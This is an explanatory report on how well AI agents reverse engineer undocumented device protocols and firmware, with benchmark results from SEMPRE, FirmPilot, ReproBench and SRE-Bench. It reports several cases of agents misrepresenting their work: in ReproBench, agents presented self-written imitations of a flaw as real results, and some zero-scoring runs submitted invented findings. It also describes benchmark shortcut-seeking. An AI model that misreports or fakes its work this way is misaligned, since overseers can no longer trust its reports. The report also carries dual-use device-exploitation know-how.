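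In the bank card work, however, the researchers already knew how to write the messages. A translation program, or mapper, turned each abstract input into a real card command and each reply into an abstract output. Radboud University's *Learning bankcard with a manual constructed mapper* reports that the whole test program was just over 300 lines of code, so writing it took little work, but it required knowledge of the card's commands. For TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, the researchers likewise chose which messages the learner could send, as Radboud University's collection of learned models shows. A learner cannot discover a command that is missing from its list. On a device with a private protocol, L\* can therefore find the order of the messages only after another method has recovered their format. If the messages are encrypted, the mapper also needs the keys.

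Active learning carries a physical risk that the other methods don't, because each query is a real command, sent without knowing whether it will switch on a light or a heater.

### Adding a language model

Older tools for protocol inference depend on handwritten rules. BinPRE, for instance, failed to recognise a file name because it contained a slash. Xu and colleagues replaced many of these rules with a language model in SEMPRE, which they published in October 2026. Like Polyglot, SEMPRE starts from a message and a program that processes it, and uses taint analysis to record how the program handles each byte. It also records loops, which often indicate a variable-length part of the message.

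OpenAI's model o3 then proposes up to five places where the next field could end, scores them against the recorded evidence, and continues from the most plausible ones. If part of the message seems to contain another message with its own protocol, the system analyses that part separately. Next, the model gives each field a type and, where possible, a function. The system keeps the labels that the model rates as reliable and uses them to divide the uncertain parts again. For example, a reliable length field fixes where the following field ends.

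Xu and colleagues tested SEMPRE on 360 messages from eight common protocols, several of them industrial. Its F1 for fields was 0.76, while six earlier systems scored between 0.09 and 0.39. Its F1 for field types was 0.72, which can be compared only with BinPRE, the strongest of the six, because the other five don't predict types.

| System and test | Fields | Types | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
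| BinPRE, eight common protocols | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| o3 without the SEMPRE procedure | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| SEMPRE | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SEMPRE, told not to use knowledge of the protocols | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SEMPRE with DeepSeek-v3.1 instead of o3 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SEMPRE, three little-known protocols | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The large improvement over o3 alone suggests that the evidence from the running program and the repeated checking both matter a great deal. The choice of model also matters. With DeepSeek, the figure falls from 0.76 to 0.58, a substantial drop, although Xu and colleagues call the results comparable. o3 was already an old model by October 2026, so a current model could probably do better with the same procedure.

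All eight protocols have public documentation, and o3 had very likely read about them. When the researchers told the model not to use that knowledge, its score for fields barely changed, but its scores for types and functions fell by more than a third. The model seems to find field boundaries mainly from the evidence, but to rely much more on memory to work out what the fields mean. The test is imperfect because an instruction can't delete what a model has learned. Oddly, the instruction also made o3 on its own better at dividing internet name queries into fields, raising its score from 0.70 to 0.87.

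The three little-known protocols, which come from GitHub, are a better test of unfamiliar material, and the score for finding fields stayed high. But the test had only 26 messages, and the 0.77 score for functions comes from 57 labelled fields. On one of the three protocols, SEMPRE was slightly worse at finding fields than o3 alone. The code was also public, so o3 may have seen it in training.

Xu and colleagues also analysed ten messages from Mirai, a malicious program that takes over household devices. SEMPRE scored 0.83 for fields and divided nine of the ten messages perfectly. BinPRE scored almost zero, because Mirai reads each message twice and BinPRE's rules assume a single reading. Even after the researchers gave it information about the second reading, BinPRE reached only 0.55. Language models have an advantage over fixed rules in that they can adapt to such unexpected behaviour,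 though Mirai's source code is public too.

The scores for meaning are less impressive than they sound, because SEMPRE chooses from only five types, such as "integer" and "string", and six functions, such as "length" and "checksum". It could earn full marks for labelling byte 5 of the lamp's message as an integer without identifying that the byte controls brightness. Only about a third of the fields in the test set had a function label. SEMPRE also works with whole bytes, whereas the networks inside vehicles often pack several switches or warnings into one byte.

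SEMPRE does not infer a state machine, and even a correct one may not be enough for a language model. When *RFCLLM* (2026) tested whether models can reason about a protocol once they have its specification, the models struggled to follow paths of several steps even when given the correct state machine. An agent may be able to avoid this weakness by writing the state machine as a short program that searches for the path.

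Agents can also choose their own tools and decide what to examine next, so they work more like a human investigator. A Princeton senior thesis, *LLM-Driven Automation of Reverse Engineering for Proprietary Network Protocols* (2026), gave an agent tools for reading and running Android apps and had it analyse the apps' proprietary protocols. Experts had previously analysed six families of these protocols, and the agent fully replicated their analysis of five. Six is a small sample, and the agent may have drawn on the experts' findings if they were in the model's training data.

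The thesis then applied the agent to 108 apps. The agent examined 63 different private protocols in depth and succeeded with 39 of them (61.9%). It could decrypt the traffic for 21 of these. For the other 18, it reconstructed the protocol but could not read the contents of recorded messages. Decryption is a convenient way to check a method, because a wrong one usually produces gibberish. The agent judged that an eavesdropper could decrypt the traffic in about a quarter of the study's 119 analyses, and the thesis confirmed 93.3% of those judgements.

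The agent had difficulty with heavily disguised code, behaviour that appears only while an app is running, and apps that resist analysis tools. It also had an app to study in every case. But if the lamp has a service socket that its phone app never uses, the lamp's firmware may be the only program that handles the socket's messages.

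## What does firmware reveal, and can it be run without its device?

The lamp's firmware has to handle every message the lamp accepts, including any that arrive through its service socket. An investigator with a copy can read it or try to run it on an ordinary computer to see how it responds. AI agents have become fairly good at reading firmware. Running it without the device is much harder, and agents that have to set everything up themselves usually fail.

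### Reading the code

The lamp's firmware includes a command handler, which checks a message's type and jumps to the instructions for that type. If the handler has branches for nine types and the app uses only six, the code reveals the other three. The code also shows what the lamp does when the brightness byte is above 100.

Each branch can be traced to the hardware. The brightness branch, for example, ends by writing a number to a particular address, and an investigator who has identified the chip can look up that register in its manual. The investigator can therefore trace a message to one pin of the chip. The code doesn't show what the maker soldered to that pin, though a leftover name or the range of allowed values may hint at it.

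Much of the firmware is probably reused open-source software, so an investigator can read the published source instead of machine code. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws by having agents list the open-source projects that an image (a complete copy of a device's firmware) most likely contained, study the source code, and check their ideas against the image. When the researchers skipped these steps and just asked for flaws, the answers were often wrong and hard to check.

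Firmware images can also be too large for a single agent to analyze well. An image can hold thousands of files, and the agent tends to lose early findings before it needs them. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FIRMHIVE, a system in which any agent can create further agents, each responsible for one directory, file or function. Each agent returns its results to the agent that created it, and those working on files also use a shared store of findings.

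Using DeepSeek-V3.1, FIRMHIVE reported an average of 28.5 findings about third-party components per image, compared with 5.6 for a single agent with the same tools. Because more findings could mean more mistakes, the researchers checked samples from five tasks by hand and judged 82% of FIRMHIVE's sampled findings correct, compared with 25% of the single agent's.

The hardest task was to trace outside input through the firmware to an operation where it could do damage. FIRMHIVE flagged 1,802 cases, and the researchers confirmed 142 of the 200 they reviewed (71%). They also reviewed 100 cases that the system had dismissed and found that 26 were real. These cases concerned security flaws, but finding a device's commands also requires following a message from its arrival to its effect. An agent reading the lamp's firmware would probably find many of the commands, misread some and miss others.

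Reading firmware without running it can also miss connections between parts of the code. *FirmAgent*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, describes a router program that picks its handler from a table while running, a link that conventional static analysis tools struggle to follow.

### Getting a copy

According to *FIRMCURE* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), investigators usually get firmware from public collections, makers' download pages or the device itself. A maker that sends updates straight to its devices may not publish a firmware image. Other makers publish encrypted images that only the device is supposed to decrypt. Someone who has the device can sometimes copy its memory, but many small chips have a setting that blocks outside reading.

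Public images can also be hard to unpack or become unavailable. Chen, Egele and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Automated Dynamic Analysis for Linux-based Embedded Firmware*, collected 23,035 images from 42 makers and could extract a file system from 9,486 of them. Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *FirmPilot*, found that 880 of the 10,913 download links in a research collection no longer worked.

Agents sometimes give up on a firmware image that is available. In one *ReproBench* task (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 15 runs assumed the firmware was not public and never checked. The remaining run tried the manufacturer's download server and found the firmware there. In another task, the image was encrypted in the manufacturer's own format, and only four of 15 runs recognised that the standard unpacking tool would not work.

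A copy is enough for reading, but a device that accepts only signed updates will still reject a modified version.

### Linux and single programs

Routers, cameras and other larger devices often run Linux. Their firmware consists of a kernel, which manages the hardware, and a file system of separate programs, scripts and settings. The file names alone reveal a lot. The programs mostly reach the hardware through the kernel, and the interface between the programs and the kernel has stayed stable for decades. Chen and colleagues could therefore replace each maker's kernel, which would have crashed on unfamiliar hardware, with one they had built for an emulator.

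The lamp's firmware has no operating system, so there is no kernel to replace. It is a single program that mixes the maker's commands, reused libraries and chip-specific code in one block, usually without names, and it writes to registers directly. Chen and colleagues found images like this in their collection and judged that they would be extremely difficult to emulate without hardware documentation. Firmware with a small real-time operating system, which is designed to respond within fixed times, falls between these two kinds.

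Hong and colleagues estimate that about half of public firmware images run Linux. Nearly all the large emulation studies use Linux firmware, mostly from routers, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often lamp firmware can be emulated.

### Supplying the missing hardware

Running firmware on something other than its own hardware is called rehosting. An emulator such as QEMU, a widely used free program, carries out the processor's instructions in software. This part works well because processor makers document their instructions. The peripherals cause most of the trouble, as a simplified version of the lamp's start-up shows:

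1. The firmware writes to a control register to switch on the radio.
2. It reads the radio's status register again and again until the value changes from 0 to 1, meaning "ready".
3. On a real lamp this takes a few milliseconds. In an emulator with no radio, the value stays at 0 and the firmware never gets any further.

The firmware gets past this point only if the emulator returns a 1. It may then read the sensor, load stored settings or wait for an interrupt, and the emulator has to respond plausibly each time. Chen and colleagues found a web server that checked for the identification numbers of a supported memory chip and shut down if it didn't find them. They changed sixteen bytes in the emulator so that it returned acceptable numbers, which fixed the problem for 138 images.

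There are several ways to supply the answers.

| Approach | Where the answers come from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | Software versions of the peripherals, or a replacement kernel that stands in for them | Someone has to build them |
| Forwarding | The peripherals of a real device | Requires the device and a debugging connection |
| Inferred models | Guesses based on how the firmware uses each register | An answer can keep the firmware running and still be wrong |

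Avatar, a system from 2014, runs the firmware in an emulator but forwards requests for peripherals to the actual device. Chen and colleagues call this approach precise but hard to use on a large scale, because the analyst has to buy every device and find its debugging port, which consumer products may not have. An agent without the device can't use this approach.

P2IM (2020) and Fuzzware (2022) can run single-program firmware without its device. Hong and colleagues explain that P2IM reduces peripherals to generic categories, while Fuzzware varies the values that registers return. In the lamp's case, such a tool might detect that the firmware keeps rereading one register, treat it as a status register, and try values until the program moves on. Other tools calculate the needed value from the code, and none of these tools has to identify the register as part of a radio.

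Such tools can only infer what the firmware's behaviour reveals, so they would miss a direct link between peripherals, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a timer that starts a radio. FlexEmu instead uses a language model to build peripheral models from driver source code, but that code may not be public for an undocumented part.

### Running without working

An emulator can keep firmware running by giving it false information. Chen and colleagues' system, Firmadyne, answers many non-standard hardware requests with a generic report of success. If the lamp's firmware ran this way, it could reply "ok" to a brightness command even though no light was present.

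Skipping the hardware causes a similar problem. Hong and colleagues' system, FirmCure, removes start-up steps that only look for missing hardware, and sometimes uses a debugger to skip a check that would block the program. This makes sense if the goal is a working settings page, but the skipped steps may be the ones that matter to someone who wants to control the hardware. FirmCure also replaces the kernel, so it can't reproduce behaviour that depends on the original kernel or on special hardware, such as an encryption chip.

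How firmware behaves can also depend on stored settings. Ji and colleagues give an example of router code that runs only if one of two settings has the right value. An emulated device often starts with default or guessed settings, so it may ignore a command that a real one would carry out. Some devices also depend on other devices to start. For example, many car controllers won't finish starting until other controllers on the same network respond.

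Emulated firmware can still help predict some of a real device's behavior. If it rejects a message because of a bad checksum, a real lamp very probably would too, because the same code does the checking. But if it reports a brightness of forty percent, it has at most written a number to a register. The emulation would also lack the circuit that dims an overheated lamp.

### Emulation rates since 2016

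Of the 9,486 firmware images that Chen and colleagues unpacked, 8,591 began to start up in Firmadyne, 2,797 ran well enough for it to work out their network settings, and 1,971 answered a ping, a short message that tests whether a computer is reachable. Fewer than half of those 1,971 appeared to offer a settings page.

*FirmAE* (2020) used a stricter standard, counting an image as a success only if its web server also ran. It found that simple workarounds could avoid many emulation failures, even when their causes were quite different. Its system succeeded with 892 of 1,124 router and camera images, compared with 183 for Firmadyne.

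Both systems rely on fixed rules, but two systems from 2026 use agents. Shen and colleagues' FirmPilot has one agent that searches the web for information about the device, one that plans, and three that repair start-up files, stored settings and network connections. The agents can propose only certain types of change. Ordinary software applies each change and restarts the firmware, and the result determines whether it counts as progress. In FirmCure, one agent decides which start-up steps to remove, and specialist agents then repair crashes, missing files and web faults one at a time.

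| System | Images | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmadyne | 9,486 unpacked images | Answers a ping | 20.8% |
| Firmadyne, tested by FirmAE's developers | 1,124 from routers and cameras | Runs, including its web server | 16.3% |
| FirmAE | The same 1,124 | Runs, including its web server | 79.4% |
| FirmAE, tested by Shen and colleagues | 10,033 from a broader collection | Gives a readable web reply | 25.5% |
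| FirmPilot | The same 10,033 | Gives a readable web reply | 52.4% |
| FirmCure | 21 | Handles web requests such as a login | 90.5% |

FirmAE's success rate fell from 79% to 25% on the broader collection, which suggests that its rules suited the kinds of image its developers had studied. FirmPilot does only slightly better than FirmAE on FirmAE's own benchmark, at 82.2%, but doubles FirmAE's rate on the broader collection. Success requires only a readable reply, however, so a redirect or a password request counts even if nothing behind it works.

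FirmCure's standard is more demanding, but 21 images are too few for a reliable rate. FirmAE succeeded on only two, so the images were probably harder than average. Six worked as soon as FirmCure removed the hardware-dependent steps. On the two that failed, its agents kept trying plausible but ineffective repairs until time ran out. In a sample of six images, the model cost about $2.18 per image, and none took longer than half an hour. Hong and colleagues say repairing the same faults by hand often takes several hours.

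Most of these gains may come from the procedures that experts built around the models. Shen and colleagues also gave the 10,033 images to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same time limit and basic tools. It succeeded with 5.4% of them and used 291 times as much text per image as FirmPilot. Claude Code seems to have run on the same inexpensive model as FirmPilot, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do. It also got 231 images working that FirmPilot could not.

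### Starting from a catalogue number

FirmPilot and FirmCure start with the right image and a purpose-built procedure. In September 2026, He and colleagues tested whether agents could do the whole job themselves, using 30 known security flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices. Given only a flaw's number in a public catalogue, the agent had to find the firmware, run it and show that the flaw was real. Five models attempted each task three times, for 450 runs in total.

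The researchers scored each stage separately. An agent could earn almost nothing in the last two stages unless it ran the device's actual program.

| Stage | Average score, best of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | 13.9 of 15 |
| Obtaining the firmware, unpacking it and finding the relevant program | About 24 of 45, calculated from the total |
| Running the program | 3.7 of 20 |
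| Triggering the flaw | 2.8 of 20 |

In 45% of the runs, the agent wrote its own program to imitate the flaw and presented this as the result. The reports were often coherent and the demonstrations repeatable, but they did not involve the device's firmware. In another 21%, the agent found the right program but could not get it running, often quitting after one or two errors. It failed to obtain the correct image in 17% and failed to unpack it in 8%.

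Imitating a device would be especially misleading when its interface is undocumented. If an agent builds a simulated lamp from its guesses about the protocol, the simulation will match those guesses even if the real lamp would not. A grader who saw only the agent's report might also believe the guesses were correct.

Agents succeeded fully in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw, across 16 runs. In six of these runs, the device used the same type of processor as the test computer, so the program needed no emulation. The other ten runs were emulated. Six of them used a version of the maker's operating system intended for virtual machines. In the other four, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, ran programs from router firmware in an emulator and supplied substitutes for the missing settings. He and colleagues conclude that success was possible only when the processor types matched,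 but the ten emulated runs contradict that.

The four runs show that an agent can do the difficult version of the task, though rarely. GLM-5.2 had the best overall score, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and He and colleagues credit its persistence in searching for firmware and its better backup plans. Giving up early may be easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. Stronger models have appeared since, so the 3.7 is probably too low for the best agents. However, He and colleagues picked flaws with plenty of public information and obtainable firmware, which made the test easier. A device with an undocumented interface may have neither.

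### Without the device

In an October 2026 report, Bajaj and colleagues describe a case in which evidence from a real device corrected a finding based on its firmware. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to examine firmware from small devices, with people available to help. An agent found blank encryption keys in one image and reported a flaw in the device's Bluetooth security. When the researchers required it to validate the claim, it studied captured Bluetooth traffic, recognised that the device's settings never activated the relevant code, and withdrew the finding.

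The agent correctly saw that the code contained blank keys but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Bajaj and colleagues found that agents could not identify flaws reliably unless a person insisted on validation. The agents also needed people to obtain and handle equipment. One asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a receiver that records radio traffic, and recommended particular models. The researchers describe their impressions of undisclosed products and give no success rate. They also state that agents can find a working emulator configuration by themselves, but they offer no measurements to support this and elsewhere describe emulation as an area where agents could contribute next.

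An agent that had the lamp's firmware but no lamp could probably recover much of the message format and a list of likely commands. If it also got the firmware running in an emulator, it could test those messages as often as it liked, restart the emulator to undo a lockout, and guess wrong without switching on a real heater. For a router, which works mostly in software, this might be enough to learn a large part of the interface. The emulator doesn't reproduce the physical effects of a lamp, pump or robot, so the agent would have to infer them from names, registers and similar products. If it later got access to a real lamp, it might have only a handful of commands left to try, with a camera or a person to report what the light did.

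## How well do AI agents analyse binaries they have never seen?

A copy of the lamp's firmware is a binary, a program in the form that a processor runs. The best agents now analyse unfamiliar binaries very well. In a large private test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88% of the binaries in a single attempt with no safety restrictions or spending limit. Under public conditions, most models solved fewer than a third, and some solved almost none.

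### What a binary leaves out

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Suppose one line of the lamp's source code means "if the message type is 3, set the brightness to the requested level". The processor needs the line's logic but not its names or comments. A disassembler lists the binary's instructions in readable form, and a decompiler reconstructs something like source code. For this line, the decompiler might produce "if value 1 is 3, call function 212 with value 2". An analyst still has to find out that function 212 sets the brightness.

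Compilers can leave the original names in the binary as symbols, but many makers strip these out. Makers can also obfuscate the code, deliberately making it harder to follow without changing what it does, or keep it encrypted until the program runs. Ordinary optimisation and static linking also make a binary harder for people to read, because optimisation rearranges instructions to run faster and static linking copies library code into the program, where it mixes with the maker's own.

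An analyst can read a binary without running it (static analysis), watch it run (dynamic analysis) or do both. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) found that every reviewed agent system that used dynamic analysis also used static analysis. Some code appears only while a program is running, so static analysis alone can miss it. But agents are slow, so during dynamic analysis a program with a strict time limit may stop before the agent has finished examining it.

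### Nineteen private programs

SRE-Bench, a benchmark released in August 2026, consists of 19 private programs that Spence and colleagues commissioned from experts. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code, compared with averages of 36 to 526 lines in three earlier reverse engineering benchmarks.

| Domain | What the agent has to do | Programs | Binaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Write a client that can use a private protocol | 4 | 64 |
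| File format | Write a decoder for a private archive format | 4 | 64 |
| Game | Trigger hidden behaviours that normal play never reaches | 4 | 64 |
| Malware | Remove a harmless imitation of malware without damaging other data | 4 | 64 |
| Firmware | Take control of a locked chip | 3 | 6 |

Each program outside the firmware domain comes in 16 versions. Eight are unprotected and cover every combination of optimisation, stripping and linking, and eight have different kinds of protection. The firmware programs vary only in optimisation. This gives 262 binaries, or instances, with six tasks each, or 1,572 tasks in total. The programs in a domain implement the same design in different programming languages, so the benchmark covers far fewer than 262 independent problems.

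Ordinary software, not a language model, grades every task. Spence and colleagues wrote a private solution for each program that earns full marks, which proves that the tasks are possible. They also had agents search for ways to score without doing the analysis. In one early version, the binary contained the name of a hidden game behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching the binary's text. The researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

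In the public test, each agent worked in an isolated environment for up to 500 steps and six hours, without learning its score. All agents had the same tools, including a decompiler, a debugger and a program for examining network traffic. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that agents disassembled and decompiled code in nearly every run, whatever their score. Access to tools therefore does not explain the large differences between models.

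### A protocol and a locked chip

The protocol domain resembles communicating with the lamp by studying its phone app. The agent gets a client program and five partial recordings of its encrypted traffic, but no specification. It has to write its own client, which connects to a live server and may send at most 64 messages. The server measures how far the client gets.

The first task is to complete the opening exchange that sets up encryption. The next four are to gain higher privileges, keep up with changing encryption keys, move the session to a new connection and satisfy a hidden condition in a message filter. The sixth requires the client to do all of this in one session without breaking the protocol's rules. Each session uses a new key, so replaying recorded messages doesn't work. The encryption has a standard structure but altered constants, so an agent can't identify it by looking for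 familiar numbers.

The firmware domain is even closer to an undocumented hardware interface. The target is an invented secure microcontroller (a small chip that combines a processor with peripherals) with partly encrypted firmware. The agent gets the binary and a serial console, which is a text connection to an emulated version of the chip. It can send 5,000 commands per session.

The agent is told only that it should take control of the device and that the score runs from 0 to 6. It has to discover the stages itself. It must first work out how to format a command, then find a restricted maintenance function, get past several forms of authentication, and finally gain full privileges. Most of the chip's dozens of peripherals are decoys. Some code that looks important for security does nothing, and values the agent needs are in parts that look irrelevant.

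SRE-Bench gives the agent a device's firmware and a working emulator of the device, so it measures how well the agent can understand the firmware. The agent doesn't have to get the firmware running, which was the step where He and colleagues' agents did so badly.

### Results under public conditions

Spence and colleagues tested eight models in the public setting, with the developers' safeguards switched on where available. The scores below exclude runs that produced no result to grade, either because the model refused on safety grounds or because it reached its text limit.

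| Model | Graded runs, of 262 | Average score, of 6 | Fully solved | Scored zero | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | 3.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | 16.1% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | 43.0% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | 46.1% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | 56.5% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 63.4% | $0.50 |
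| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% | 73.4% | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0.0% | 82.8% | $26.60 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead depends partly on how missing runs are counted. It solved 149 binaries, which is 82.3% of its graded runs but 56.9% of all 262. If missing runs count as zero, its average score drops to about 3.8, barely ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 3.6. The higher figures are better evidence of the model's skill, but the lower ones describe what a member of the public could get from it.

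The domains also differ a great deal. This table gives the average score out of six.

| Model | Protocol | File format | Game | Malware | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.84 | 6.00 | none graded | 5.72 | none graded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.88 | 4.16 | 3.57 | 2.06 | 6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 0.19 | 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 4.67 |
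| GPT-5.5 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.31 | 3.17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.59 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

Most models did comparatively well on protocols and firmware, the two domains closest to hardware interfaces. The firmware scores are fragile because they come from only six binaries, all for the same invented chip. GPT-6 Astra has no public firmware score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 6.00 across five graded runs, but Vals AI counts its unfinished sixth run as a zero and gives it 5.00. Four of the five successful runs were cheap, at $13 to $27 each.

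### Results without restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran five models internally, with safeguards off and no budget limit. They used their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, instead of the simpler program that ran the public tests. Each model attempted every binary four times at the highest effort setting. The domain figures below show how often a single attempt earned all six points, averaged across programming languages.

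| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 94.5% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| File format | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 99.6% |
| Game | 68.4% | 53.5% | 12.5% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| Malware | 88.3% | 83.6% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Firmware | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| All binaries, one attempt (pass@1) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% |
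| All binaries, at least one of four (pass@4) | 99.2% | 98.1% | 68.7% | 72.5% | 61.8% |

All five models solved every protocol binary within four attempts, and four of them took full control of the emulated chip every time. These two domains are therefore too easy to separate the strongest models. They are also the domains that matter most for undocumented interfaces, so the overall scores understate how well the weaker models in this group handle such interfaces.

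Most of the remaining difficulty is in the game and malware domains. One explanation may be access to an oracle, which lets the agent check its work. The emulated chip responds to commands, and an agent working on the file format can test its decoder on files it has compressed itself, but the game gives no sign when a hidden behaviour occurs. Spence and colleagues did not test this explanation. Malware scores also depended on how well the agent understood the task. Adding one sentence about how malware cleanup is graded raised Opus 5.5's overall result from 76.3% to 82.1%.

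The test setting mattered almost as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of its graded binaries in the public test and 55.8% in the internal one. Different agent software and looser limits probably explain much of this gap. Refusals can't, because 254 of the 262 public runs were graded. The amount of reasoning mattered even more. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 5.8% of binaries per attempt, while at maximum effort it produced about eight times as much text and solved nearly ten times as many. A modest score from a quick, cheap test could therefore badly understate what a model can do.

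OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise reports 88.0% for one attempt and 99.2% within four. Achieving the second figure requires a way to identify the correct attempt. For 69 of the 262 binaries, GPT-6 Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and the researchers used their private grader to tell them apart.

### Missing names and hidden code

Stripping the symbols lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71%, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same with and without symbols. Weaker models apparently depend on names to work out what code is for.

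Optimisation and static linking trouble human analysts but barely affected the four strongest models. An agent that understood machine instructions well would be unaffected, so this result doesn't show that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means, although DAPLab, a Columbia University lab involved in the benchmark, suggests it does. Removing the names is a better test, and the strongest model passed it.

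Deliberate protection was a much bigger obstacle. Radey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two common obfuscation techniques each reduced successful decompilation by more than 70%, and in April 2026 they expected agents to fail on obfuscated commercial programs. SRE-Bench uses considerably stronger protection, which encrypts a program in small pieces, each with its own key, and in some versions decrypts a piece only when the program needs it. The keys depend partly on whether someone is watching the program run, so an analyst who attaches a debugger gets a wrong key and useless code, with no obvious check to remove.

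In the public setting, this protection reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10, though each point cost about 1.5 times as much. The expectation was right for most models, but within months it no longer held for the best one.

Spence and colleagues also placed polite notices in protected programs, asking AI agents not to reverse engineer them. Capable agents recognised in a single step that the notices did nothing. In one case, a notice even helped an agent find the protected code.

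The protection suite needs Linux, so it can't protect single-program firmware like the lamp's. SRE-Bench's firmware has built-in defences, including the encryption and decoys. The six firmware binaries provide little evidence about other ways of hardening a small device.

### Agents compared with people

SRE-Bench has no human scores, but two connected studies allow a comparison between people and AI models on much smaller programs. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) observed 24 self-described experts and 24 novices for a total of 109 hours. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) later gave nine AI models the same two binaries that the human participants had analysed. One binary, RPC, is a server with its own protocol that combines encoding, compression and encryption. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager.

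Both programs have 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. People and agents could read them in IDA Pro, a professional reverse-engineering tool, but could not run them. Each participant then explained in writing how to reach some protected data. In the comparison with agents, an explanation could earn up to seven points for understanding.

| Group or model | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
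| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the top people on both tasks, RPC and Secrets. They averaged about 11 minutes per binary, while the top people took 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. The other six models were less consistent, and the four weakest each averaged 3.4 or less on both tasks.

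The comparison probably overstates the agents' ability somewhat. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training. Doria and colleagues also ranked people by points per minute, so the top ten were not necessarily the ten who understood the most. And matching people on 450 lines of code is weak evidence that agents would do so on 17,000. On the other hand, all of these models are older than the strongest ones in SRE-Bench.

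The agents also investigated differently from people. On RPC, the top human participants mostly moved between functions that call one another, and 86% of their function views were returns to code they had already seen. They renamed functions and added comments as they learned. The three best models jumped between unconnected functions in 82% of their moves, returned to earlier code in only 8% of their views, and never renamed anything, though the tools allowed it. Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach "greedy fetching". Both groups saw nearly the whole program.

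Greedy fetching works when the whole program fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, decompiled code filled a million-token window (tokens are pieces of words) for 1.9% of the binaries that come with Linux and 39.1% of Windows applications. Firmware for a device as simple as a lamp would usually fit. For more complex devices, an agent would have to choose what to read and keep notes, as people do.

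Some weak results came from poor use of tools, which testers can easily mistake for an inability to understand the code. In about 70% of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made no more than two useful tool calls, then submitted a report with invented findings. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to find the code itself, but 6.8 when Doria and colleagues put the complete decompiled program in its prompt.

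The earlier study measured uplift, or how much better people do with AI than without it. Each participant had help from a language model on one of the two binaries. With that help, novices nearly doubled their rate of understanding, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and reached the level of experts. Experts gained almost nothing. The study used models from the GPT-4o era, so its results mostly show how much such models helped in 2024 and 2025.

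Even then, models helped more with standard algorithms than with custom code, which matters for private interfaces. Experts using a model analysed four standard algorithms faster but spent longer on two functions with custom logic. One of those two functions handled incoming requests, much like the part of the lamp's firmware that processes commands. Models also correctly named 85% of the functions containing well-known algorithms, compared with 57% of the others. A model's suggestion led three participants to report a security flaw that did not exist. SRE-Bench's protocol results suggest that the best agents have since become much better with custom code.

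### Where agents get stuck

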